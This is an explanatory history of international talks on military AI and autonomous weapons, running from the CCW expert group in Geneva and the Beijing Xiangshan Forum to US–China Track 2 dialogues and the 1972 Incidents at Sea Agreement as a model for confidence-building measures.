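# Military AI risk assessment and security dialogues among states, from the first UN talks to the 2026 Xiangshan Forum proposal

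## The Xiangshan Forum, its proposal on AI, and the terms used in such talks

On 16 September 2026, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, proposed that states hold security dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI), outer space and the deep sea. He was speaking at the opening of the 13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum, an annual defence conference. He also called for risk assessment, exchange of experience and rule-making, as the Chinese outlet Kankan News reported in *董军喊话防范新兴领域军事化滥用 加强安全对话与规则制定* (2026).

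By then, governments had been talking about AI and weapons for twelve years. The talks began in 2014 at the United Nations in Geneva, with weapons that choose their own targets, and have since expanded to most military uses of AI. They have produced voluntary declarations and some channels of communication, but no treaty. Dong's four elements would require a state to give up very different amounts. A government can attend a dialogue without giving anything up, but sharing a risk assessment means revealing something about its own systems, and rule-making means accepting limits on them. Progress on any of these depends partly on the kind of meeting where it is discussed.

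### From scholars' meeting to ministers' forum

The China Association for Military Science launched the forum in 2006 as a "Track 2" meeting on Asia-Pacific security, according to Zheng's *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum promotes solutions to global security governance challenges* (2025). Diplomats use "tracks" to sort talks roughly by who takes part. In Track 1, officials speak for their governments, as in Dong's separate meetings with defence officials from North Korea, Mauritania, Gabon and Somalia during the 2026 forum (People's Daily, *China urges joint efforts to address security challenges as int'l forum closes*, 2026). In Track 2, as in the early Xiangshan meetings, only private experts take part, and nothing they say commits a state. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, as the forum does now.

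These labels are often used more loosely than their definitions allow. Wong and Wang's *US and China need semi-official line* quotes the Fudan University scholar Wu Xinbo, who proposed a "Track 1.5" committee of scholars, experts and former officials from China and the United States. Strictly, this is Track 2, since former officials hold no office. The word "private" also needs some care when the state employs the experts. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy* points out that the association behind Xiangshan is subordinate to an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, so even the scholars' version of the forum had a military host.

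The forum became a track-1.5 event in 2014, when China's defence ministry backed its fifth meeting. More than 300 people attended, with official delegations from 47 countries, according to China Daily's *NO.9 Xiangshan Forum was upgraded to a track-1.5 event* (2014). The forum also began meeting annually that year instead of every two years. A fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, writing in China Daily (2015), recalled the earlier version as "a forum for 30 scholars" and said that the PLA wanted, first of all, "a louder voice" from the larger one.

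The Beijing Xiangshan Forum has grown from just over 10 participating countries in its early days to more than 100 now, according to China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026). Feng and Li's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (2026) reports that about 2,000 guests came in 2026 and that the defence ministers of Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Cambodia and Belarus took part in the plenary sessions. Russian and Ukrainian representatives shared a stage.

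The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing hosts discussions but does not negotiate or adopt treaties. The 2026 programme, as described beforehand in Xinhua's *Upcoming Xiangshan Forum in Beijing to focus on advancing stability, security* (2026), consisted of four plenary sessions, eight parallel sessions and some closed-door seminars on sensitive subjects such as the war in Ukraine. Analysts interviewed by Choi and Wang for *China's top security conference about 'clarifying positions'* expected an earlier edition to clarify positions but solve little. A proposal made at the forum therefore binds no government, including China's, until governments take it up elsewhere.

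The forum has a second host, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies. Nimbalkar argues in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* that the hosts' links to the army and the state let Beijing turn discussion into policy in a way that an independent think tank cannot. This is plausible for China's own policy, but not for that of other countries, whose delegations go home without a text to implement. Nimbalkar also gives no example of a rule on AI that came about this way.

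The Xiangshan Forum is usually compared with the Shangri-La Dialogue, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, has run in Singapore since 2002. Both are conferences of speeches and side meetings that adopt no treaties, but they differ in who attends. The United States and its allies tend to send ministers to Singapore. Washington sent a deputy assistant secretary of defense to Xiangshan in 2024 and only the defence attaché from its Beijing embassy in 2025, according to Li's *China gathers allies to shape global security vision* (2025). Dong stayed away from Singapore in 2025 and again in 2026, when a general from China's National Defence University led the delegation, according to Dawn's *Chinese defence minister to skip Shangri-La Dialogue amid Iran, Taiwan questions* (2026). In a June 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore,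 Benjamin Ho called this a lost opportunity for Beijing, which relies on Xiangshan to set its agenda.

The United States has tended to send junior delegates to the forum where China makes its proposals. This is awkward for a proposal about AI, because the United States is the state with which China would most need to compare risks. Dong and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, can still talk in other ways, and they spoke by telephone shortly before the 2025 forum.

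### Weapons, advice and error

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, including in logistics, intelligence, targeting and weapons. A language model that summarizes a day's intelligence reports for staff officers is one example. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that multilateral talks covered only autonomous weapons until recently, and that the General Assembly took up the wider subject in late 2024.

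An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines it in much the same way in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Under this definition, it is an autonomous weapon if its software picks out a vehicle and dives on it unprompted, but not if an operator has to approve each strike.

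States dispute where the line runs because it determines what a ban would cover. Puscas (2023), in *AI Risks Taxonomy*, a study for the same UN institute, observes that some autonomous functions in loitering munitions are latent for now, but that operational needs or competition could change this. An outsider who inspects such a drone may therefore be unable to tell which side of the line it will fall on when used.

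An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, but a person makes the decision. For example, a battle-management program might combine drone video with intercepted radio traffic and give a commander a list of targets to choose from. The consequences can be as grave as those of autonomous weapons, because a bad recommendation may lead to a decision to use lethal force, though Puscas grants that the risks of decision support may appear smaller. The Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, asked the UN Secretary-General and governments to treat decision support for the use of force as a pressing concern.

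Much of the worry is about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it. The standard example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which fired on friendly forces in several incidents in the early 2000s. Puscas attributes these incidents to operators who trusted the system too much and to poorly designed displays that made it harder for them to see that they should step in, rather than to a technical failure. People who distrust a system may also ignore it when it is right. Training and good displays are meant to match operators' trust to what the system can do, which Puscas describes as an enduring problem. A rule that "a human must decide" therefore guarantees that a person approves the action, but not that the person has the time or information to refuse.

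Inadvertent escalation is the unintended growth of a conflict through error or misreading. Suppose an AI early-warning tool misclassifies an exercise as preparation for an attack. The state using it raises its alert level, and its rival sees the higher alert, finds no innocent explanation and raises its own. Puscas uses the term more narrowly, for cases where one side deliberately takes a step that it considers harmless but the other finds intolerable. In Puscas's usage, "accidental" escalation comes from the incorrect use of a weapon. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better testing and training may prevent an accident, but they don't help two governments that disagree about which steps are harmless, which have to tell each other what they would find intolerable.

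### What a state takes on when it agrees

Dong's phrase "rule-making" could refer to several quite different things, and the differences between them run through the whole history of these talks.

The lightest form of agreement is a joint statement, in which two or more governments express a shared view, for instance that humans and not machines should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It normally creates no legal duty, and little besides some embarrassment deters a government from contradicting it.

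A political declaration goes further and usually lists actions that the endorsing states say they will take, such as training the people who operate AI systems or reviewing the legality of new weapons. These are public promises, so others can criticize a government that breaks them. But no court can enforce the declaration, and a later government can drop it without any formal procedure.

A confidence-building measure is a step a state takes to make another state less likely to misread it, such as giving notice before a test, keeping a hotline staffed or handing over agreed information. The US think tank CNAS (2021) proposed such measures for AI, arguing that all countries share an interest in preventing a war that nobody wants. The obligations are narrow and fairly easy to observe, since the other state knows, for example, whether its hotline calls are answered. Some measures are part of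 treaties, but most of those under discussion for AI would be voluntary, so a state that stopped notifying would break no law. Their weakness is that the sender chooses what goes into a notification. When UNIDIR (2023) launched a project on confidence-building measures for military AI, it wrote that they can clarify intent and help manage risks but cannot replace arms control treaties.

A treaty is binding under international law. A state that ratifies one must carry it out in good faith, cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so, and must normally follow the treaty's rules for withdrawal. For the other parties to know whether a state complies, the treaty also needs verification, which adds a duty to let others check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states declare their relevant factories and admit international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention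 is just as binding but has no inspectorate. Its members instead exchange yearly reports as a confidence-building measure.

The legal form of an agreement and the means of checking it are separate questions, and talks on AI can stall over either. David Santoro, president of the Pacific Forum, a US think tank, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times during the 2026 Xiangshan meeting that arms control for AI was not yet possible and that dialogue was the best available course (Feng and Shen, 2026, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*). Obaid Al Ketbi, a former general from the United Arab Emirates, asked for more than dialogue in the forum's session on AI governance. He wanted governments to set clear red lines and experts to carry out verification.

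### The risks under discussion

Four kinds of risk recur in the talks: technical failure, human error in using a system, escalation between states, and misuse of the technology or its spread to armed groups. Puscas uses six categories, which fit fairly easily under these four.

Technical failure often comes from what engineers call brittleness, which means that a system performs well in testing but fails in conditions its training data did not cover. Training may also lead a system to link unrelated things. Puscas gives the hypothetical example of an uncrewed ground vehicle whose navigation system has encountered trees near a warehouse and now associates the two. An enemy can cause failures deliberately by corrupting the training data or by altering the system's inputs too slightly for a person to notice. Breaking into a model at the company that developed a drone can be enough to make the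 drone misidentify its targets, without any access to the drone itself. Such attacks often take less expertise than building the model did, and developers cannot always patch the weakness as they would in ordinary software.

Human error includes too much trust in the machine (automation bias), too little trust in it, and lack of training. It can occur even when the machine works as designed, so a technical test of the machine alone will miss it.

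AI can also lead to escalation between states in ways other than the false warning described above. It can speed up fighting until leaders have little time to calm a crisis. A state that sees AI give its opponent an overwhelming advantage in conventional forces may feel entitled to use nuclear weapons. Forged video can push a government towards striking first. Escalation is the one kind of risk that a state cannot assess by looking only at its own systems, because it depends on how a rival will interpret them. This gives rivals their most obvious motive to talk.

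Misuse and spread are a different sort of problem because the danger may come from people who are not part of the talks. Once AI software exists, others can adapt it at very little cost and carry it across borders almost without restriction, and armed groups can run it on cheap drones. Puscas also points to research in which freely available software designed new toxic molecules, but cautions that a design on a computer is still some way from a physical weapon.

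In practice the four kinds combine. An attacker may exploit a technical flaw, and an operator who trusts the system too much may not notice the attack. If this leads to a strike on the wrong target, the state that was hit cannot quickly tell whether corrupted data or a deliberate order caused it.

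## 2014 to 2022: United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the first debates in Beijing

The first talks between governments dealt only with autonomous weapon systems, a small part of these risks. They took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states concluded in 1980. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen) calls it an umbrella treaty because states can add protocols to it, each dealing with a type of weapon that causes soldiers unnecessary suffering or strikes civilians indiscriminately. At the end of 2018 the treaty had 125 parties and five protocols. In 1995, before laser weapons designed to blind people had spread, states agreed on a protocol banning them. Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons hoped to repeat that.

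The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013, according to SIPRI (2021), a Swedish peace research institute. In 2014, 2015 and 2016 they held informal meetings, where diplomats listened to specialists and took no binding decisions. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS. Many of its speakers are diplomats, despite the name. States outside the treaty can observe the Group, and international organisations and campaigners can attend, whereas expert groups under the UN General Assembly admit only member states, according to SIPRI.

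The Group first met in November 2017. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Acheson (2017) wrote that most states already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. But the Group does not vote, so a majority could not start negotiations. The delegations also disagreed about what the negotiations would cover.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

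In April 2018 delegations could not even agree on whether autonomous weapons existed. According to a United Nations summary of that month's discussions, some held that existing systems were outside the scope of the talks, while others thought that armies already had such weapons. The disagreement matters because if the talks cover only future weapons, a state can accept a ban without giving up anything in its arsenal.

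Delegations also disagreed about the word "lethal". Some considered it essential because it was in the Group's mandate. A growing number questioned whether it belonged there, as Pytlak (2018), in *Lethal [autonomous] weapon*, reported from the session. A drone that finds and destroys an empty radar truck kills nobody, but its software selects the target in the same way as the software of a drone sent to attack people.

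China proposed an unusually narrow definition that April, with five features it called essential. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, quotes all five. The table below applies them to a loitering munition that dives on vehicles without an operator's approval.

| China's criterion (2018) | Meaning | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries a large enough payload to kill | Meets it: the drone has a warhead |
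| Full autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any time during the task | Debatable: nobody approves the strike, but a person chose the search area and launched the drone |
| No possibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Fails it if the operator can call off the attack by radio |
| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target | Fails it: the software looks for vehicles |
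| Self-evolution | The weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands what it can do | Fails it: the software does not change in flight |

The drone clearly meets one criterion and perhaps a second. Since China called all five essential, a weapon that fails any one of them falls outside the definition. Removing the radio link would make the drone impossible to recall, but it would still fall outside the definition because it searches for a particular type of target and does not learn during its mission. A weapon that met all five criteria would be impossible to stop, would attack anyone it came across and would teach itself new behaviour as it operated. Few commanders would want such a weapon near their own troops, and the law of war already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target.

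Gregory Allen, in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and thought a ban based on it would be unnecessary and useless. Such a ban would certainly not have restricted China's own industry. Allen's example is the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram armed drone that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan sold to the United Arab Emirates and advertised as able to carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. According to Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), the Chinese weapons that their makers describe as autonomous were developed from the country's existing drones and missiles. Such weapons are unlikely to be indiscriminate by design or impossible to stop.

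China nevertheless got credit for supporting a ban. On 13 April 2018, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. But the delegation stressed that the ban should cover only use, which would leave states free to develop and stockpile the weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, the position paper China had released a few days earlier did not support a ban agreement.

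Allen did not conclude from this that Chinese officials were insincere. States have often deplored an arms race while taking part in it, and a government may want limits that apply to everyone but refuse to hold back alone. That reasoning is a weaker excuse for the narrow definition, because a broader one would also have applied to everyone.

### Who wanted a treaty, and who did not

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a much broader definition, under which the loitering munition in the table counts as autonomous. The ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that behave unpredictably, such as weapons controlled by machine learning, and to restrict the rest. Under these rules, an army could use the loitering munition against vehicles, within limits, if its software behaved predictably, but could not use it to target people.

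In 2022 China began to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The ICRC welcomed the similarity to the structure of its own approach. But China still defined unacceptable weapons by its five features, so its prohibition would cover very different weapons from the ICRC's.

The Pentagon has used a similarly broad definition since 2012. The definition places few limits on the United States, which attaches no ban to it. US delegates argued that the existing law of war already applied and that automation could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. In March 2022, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed voluntary principles and good practices. According to *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), New Zealand objected that this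 text appeared to permit systems that select targets without a human operator.

Among the large military powers, Russia was the most dismissive. Its delegates argued that a new treaty was premature because no working autonomous weapons existed, and unnecessary because current law was sufficient.

On the other side, 70 parties to the CCW had called for a binding instrument by March 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots. They wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the coalition said negotiators should agree on one. Ten of these states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, proposed a roadmap in which the Group would first record the points delegations already agreed on, and the parties would then negotiate a protocol based on them.

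Palestine's delegation argued against voluntary texts. If each government decides for itself how to carry out a set of good practices, civilians' protection depends on who attacks them. A voluntary text may also give the impression that states have dealt with the problem, which takes away the pressure to do so.

Much of the dispute is about whether existing law is clear enough. Under that law, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. These judgements depend on the place and time of the attack. An operator who launches a loitering munition may make them an hour before the strike, without knowing which vehicle the drone will hit or who will be standing beside it. The United States and its partners thought that states could work out how the law applies to such cases through legal reviews and shared practice.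 The coalition Stop Killer Robots disagreed. It argued that the number of open questions in a British proposal for a manual on the subject showed that the law was unsettled and that national policies would settle it differently. This seems a strong reason for common rules, though a detailed manual that most armies followed might supply some of them without a treaty.

The dispute over how to define autonomous weapons continued after 2022. The characterisation of these weapons in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is only provisional.

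### The eleven guiding principles

Although delegations disagreed about the weapons, the CCW's parties endorsed eleven general guiding principles on them in November 2019. The United Nations' *Final report* (2019) lists these in an annex as (a) to (k). Ten dated from the previous year. According to Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, the only addition in 2019 was principle (c), on the interaction of humans and machines.

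Several principles restate or apply existing law. International humanitarian law (the law of war) applies fully to autonomous weapons (a). Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine (b), and the systems must operate within a responsible chain of human command (d). A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use (e). The interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapon is used lawfully, and how much interaction this takes depends on the circumstances and the weapon (c).

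Two principles deal with risk. Under principle (f), states should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the danger that terrorist groups will obtain the weapon or that it will spread. Under principle (g), risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies "in any weapons systems", not only autonomous ones. China, Russia and the United States all accepted this text, including its call for risk assessment, seven years before Dong Jun's speech.

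The remaining four are about policy. States should consider how the technology might help armies obey the law (h), should not describe the weapons as if they were persons (i), and should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). The CCW is "an appropriate framework" for the subject (k).

Principle (g) is less demanding than it sounds. If engineers testing a drone find that it mistakes buses for military trucks in fog, then under the principle they should assess and reduce this risk, perhaps by forbidding flights in poor visibility or requiring an operator to confirm each target. But the principle contains no method for the assessment and no error rate above which an army must abandon the weapon, and it does not require a government to show anyone the result. It also uses the word "should", while the principles on accountability and legal review use "must".

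The US government (2020) suggested in a commentary that the legal review of a new weapon would also be an opportunity to consider risk assessments. This is a sensible way to make sure the assessments are done, but it keeps them inside a national procedure whose results most governments do not publish, so a rival would learn nothing from them.

The principles also leave the main disputes open. They do not define an autonomous weapon. Principle (b) requires human responsibility, which is weaker than human control, since an officer can be responsible for a strike that nobody could stop. An introductory clause adds that the principles are "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept them without conceding anything. France and Germany presented the eleven principles elsewhere as a political declaration, which Article 36 criticised.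 The UN report describes them more modestly, as guidance for the Group's continued work, which is closer to what the parties had agreed.

### One objection is enough

The CCW makes decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether any delegation objects to a proposed decision, and it passes if none does. Governments can let a text they dislike pass by staying silent, but any one of them can block it by objecting. Acheson calls this "consensus-as-veto".

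A new protocol would need consensus at several stages. First, at their annual meeting or at the review conference normally held every five years, the parties must agree that the Group should continue, for how many days and with what task. The Group must then adopt an agenda before it can begin formal work. Delegations discuss proposals and the chair drafts a report, but any passage that one delegation will not accept must be changed or removed. The report goes back to the parties, who must agree on what to do next. If they decide to negotiate a protocol, its text also needs consensus. Even then, the protocol binds only the states that formally accept it.

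In 2019 the parties told the Group to prepare recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference, which was held from 13 to 17 December 2021. During three sessions in 2021, different delegations proposed a treaty, a political declaration, clearer guidance on existing law, and no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group could not agree on conclusions or recommendations, so it had none to send to the conference.

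The conference agreed to let the Group continue. Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* reports that the Group would meet for ten days to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, again by consensus. For 2021 the parties had allowed up to twenty days. The states that wanted a treaty had hoped for a mandate to negotiate one, but the new mandate only allowed further discussion. Acheson, who campaigns for a ban, holds Russia responsible for blocking a stronger mandate. Acheson also writes that other states developing autonomous weapons have blocked texts in the past, so some of them might have objected if Russia had not.

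The following year, a dispute over sanctions and travel halted the Group. It convened on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian delegation refused to let the meeting proceed formally. Russia argued that sanctions discriminated against its experts by making it harder for them to travel from Moscow to Geneva. Germany replied that the journey was less convenient but still possible, and Switzerland said that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The British delegation said that it had not held up the review conference three months earlier, when pandemic rules kept it from attending.

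These replies had no procedural effect, because the objection stood. The argument took up two of the week's five days, a fifth of the Group's time for the year. Russia then allowed discussion of the proposals to begin, but only informally and with the public webcast switched off. Campaigners who were not in Geneva had to rely on second-hand accounts of what states said about the US-led text and the roadmap to a treaty. The official report of the GGE on LAWS (2022) confirms that the Group met informally from 9 to 11 March and adopted its agenda on 25 July, twenty weeks after the session opened.

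In July the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, proposed a short set of substantive points for adoption. Russia effectively vetoed them, according to Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*. Delegations also spent much of an afternoon discussing how to describe their work. *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022) recounts that Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March, although other delegations had spent two days objecting. The Group eventually adopted a report without the chair's points.

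Campaigners concluded that the talks should move to a forum where no single state could block them. Governments had already negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Norway, the Netherlands, Germany and some others maintained that the CCW was the only appropriate forum, although principle (k), agreed in 2019, had described it only as "an" appropriate framework. Their position has some merit, because the states that build the most advanced weapons belong to the CCW and could ignore a treaty made elsewhere. But by 2022 the CCW talks had not produced any limits on those weapons.

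### Military AI at the Xiangshan Forum in 2018 and 2019

The Xiangshan Forum in Beijing does not adopt agreements, so it needs no consensus. It took up military AI in October 2018 with a session on "Artificial Intelligence and the Conduct of Warfare", six months after China's delegation in Geneva had called for a ban. The organisers focused mainly on how armies would use the technology, asking speakers how AI was changing the behaviour of armies and where it would most probably replace humans, according to the programme in NATO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Conduct of Warfare*.

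Rose Gottemoeller, NATO's deputy secretary general, described how the alliance was adapting to new technology and mentioned an exercise in Serbia in which drones and image-processing software helped find disaster victims. She said she looked forward to working with everyone in the room but proposed no rules or talks on AI weapons. Bertolotti, a member of the Italian delegation, reported in *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence* that Lu Jun of the Chinese Academy of Engineering spoke about facial recognition against terrorism and about uncrewed vehicles.

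Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms manufacturer Norinco, told the forum that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields and that he expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025, according to Allen, who also spoke at the session. Zeng called growing military use of AI inevitable and suggested that an "AI cluster" might replace the command structure that humans now dominate. The day before, Major General Ding Xiangrong of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had set the goal of using intelligent technology to narrow the gap with the world's leading militaries. Zeng had a commercial reason to predict demand for autonomous weapons, but Ding's speech shows that the military was also interested in the technology.

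Some speakers were more cautious about what AI could do. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a Pakistani professor, thought that it had a tactical role for the time being and would not decide a ground battle between equally capable armies, but still called for urgent investment in it. Bertolotti's *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare* reports that Leonid Konik, who headed a Russian media company, said that those who overlooked ethics would take the lead on the battlefield. If Konik was right, a state that acted ethically while others did not would be at a disadvantage. That is a fairly good argument for common rules, though Bertolotti mentions no proposal for them.

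Chinese officials and scholars did express such concerns elsewhere that year. In July, the senior legislator Fu Ying told an international conference in China that states should cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. Officials told Allen privately that AI could make governments more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that without agreed norms it could lead to misperception and unintended escalation. A scholar at a military think tank supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control", but warned that AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. All this comes from CNAS, and Allen is the only source for the private remarks. These statements suggest that some of the ideas in Dong's 2026 proposal were already circulating, though not yet in a form that China's military was ready to present to its guests.

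The 2019 forum drew more than 1,300 people and 76 official delegations. Xinhua's *9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum concludes* (2019) lists "Artificial intelligence and future warfare" among the topics. This time, speakers raised the dangers in public. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, said that replacing soldiers with machines could prevent casualties and make war more acceptable, but that it also made war easier. Huang's *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable* reports that Lora Saalman of the EastWest Institute, a US think tank, warned that a race to develop AI weapons could destabilise the global order. Saalman also spoke, in Chinese, about AI's effect on nuclear risk.

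Yao was retired and Saalman worked for a private institute, so neither could make an offer on behalf of a government. The officials who could make one spoke about other subjects. Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, used the opening address to attack foreign interference and "big stick" policies, and the US representative, Chad Sbragia, answered questions about whether Washington wanted to separate the two economies. The Jamestown Foundation did not list AI among the main themes of China's messages at the forum.

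Neither year's debate appears to have led to a proposal for official talks on military AI. But CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it and the Brookings Institution in Washington began an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019, the month of the second debate.

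## 2019 to 2022: unofficial expert talks and the first designs for confidence-building measures

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue when the US and Chinese governments had no sustained talks of their own on military AI. The two teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's annual security conference. When the pandemic stopped travel, they continued online in October 2020 and April 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

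### Former officials and their glossaries

This was a Track 2 dialogue, so nobody in it spoke for a government, but its leaders had held high office. Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua centre, had been China's vice minister of foreign affairs. John Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired four-star general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, who led the US delegation in later years (Brookings, 2025), had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. Such people have a fairly good idea of what their governments might accept.

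The first three meetings lasted a day each, and the participants kept their findings confidential until December 2020, when the leaders of the two teams published paired essays. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes four topics. The teams asked whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI weapons, and how human oversight could keep an attack proportionate and prevent escalation. They also discussed limits on the data that armies use to train such weapons, including a possible agreement not to corrupt each other's training data in ways that would make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones. The last topic was how the two countries could build international norms.

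According to Allen, both teams affirmed that AI weapons must comply with the law of war, that humans should exercise appropriate oversight or control over them, and that the talks should continue. Diplomats in Geneva had already accepted much of this in the eleven guiding principles of 2019. There was less agreement on the more original ideas. Fu wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Read literally, this would rule out all decision-support software, since no program takes responsibility. Allen did not include it in his list of agreed points. Fu also reported a Chinese proposal to grade weapons' autonomy on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that armies could specify the human role at each level.

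Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unlikely and called their spread through armed forces "all but inevitable", so Fu wanted the two governments to start official discussions on norms. Allen urged haste, arguing that armies are less willing to give up a capability once they have paid for it and built it into their plans.

The teams also decided to write parallel glossaries of AI terms, one by the US experts and one by the Chinese, so that each side could see precisely what the other meant, according to Brookings. A single shared glossary would have required them to settle every difference first. Without the glossaries, two delegations could both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" while one of them, following China's 2018 definition, meant only machines that nobody can switch off.

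Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that unofficial talks carry little risk but can achieve only limited results. The dialogue has nevertheless lasted, and its experts worked on risk tiers and crisis scenarios from 2024 to 2026. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

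Horowitz and Scharre based several of their proposals for AI on an agreement between the US and Soviet navies, which shows how a confidence-building measure works. If warship crews often point their guns at other ships to intimidate them, a captain cannot tell harassment from the start of an attack. Once both navies have promised never to do this, harmless and hostile behaviour look different, and a captain who sees no guns pointing at the ship has less reason to fire. The drawback is that a crew that aims its guns by mistake looks more dangerous than it would have without the promise.

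In the late 1960s, Soviet and US ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes by the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, held away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

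Most of the rules concern things that a crew can see. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, lists them:

- Ships stay well clear of each other and do not disrupt the other side's formations or its launching and landing of aircraft.
- A ship that is watching another keeps far enough away to avoid any risk of collision.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and do not shine lights onto the other ship's bridge.
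- Pilots approach with caution, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing dangerous near them.
- Each side broadcasts a warning three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

After a collision or a near miss, each navy passes information to the other through the other's naval attaché. Delegations also meet once a year to review the incidents. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

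Pedrozo reports that two years after the agreement entered into force, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 US and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Détente may also have contributed to the calm in these years, so the early 1980s, when relations were bad, provide better evidence of the agreement's effect. John Lehman, then navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the US delegation raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviet side complained about how US fighters closed in on its bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts both cases.

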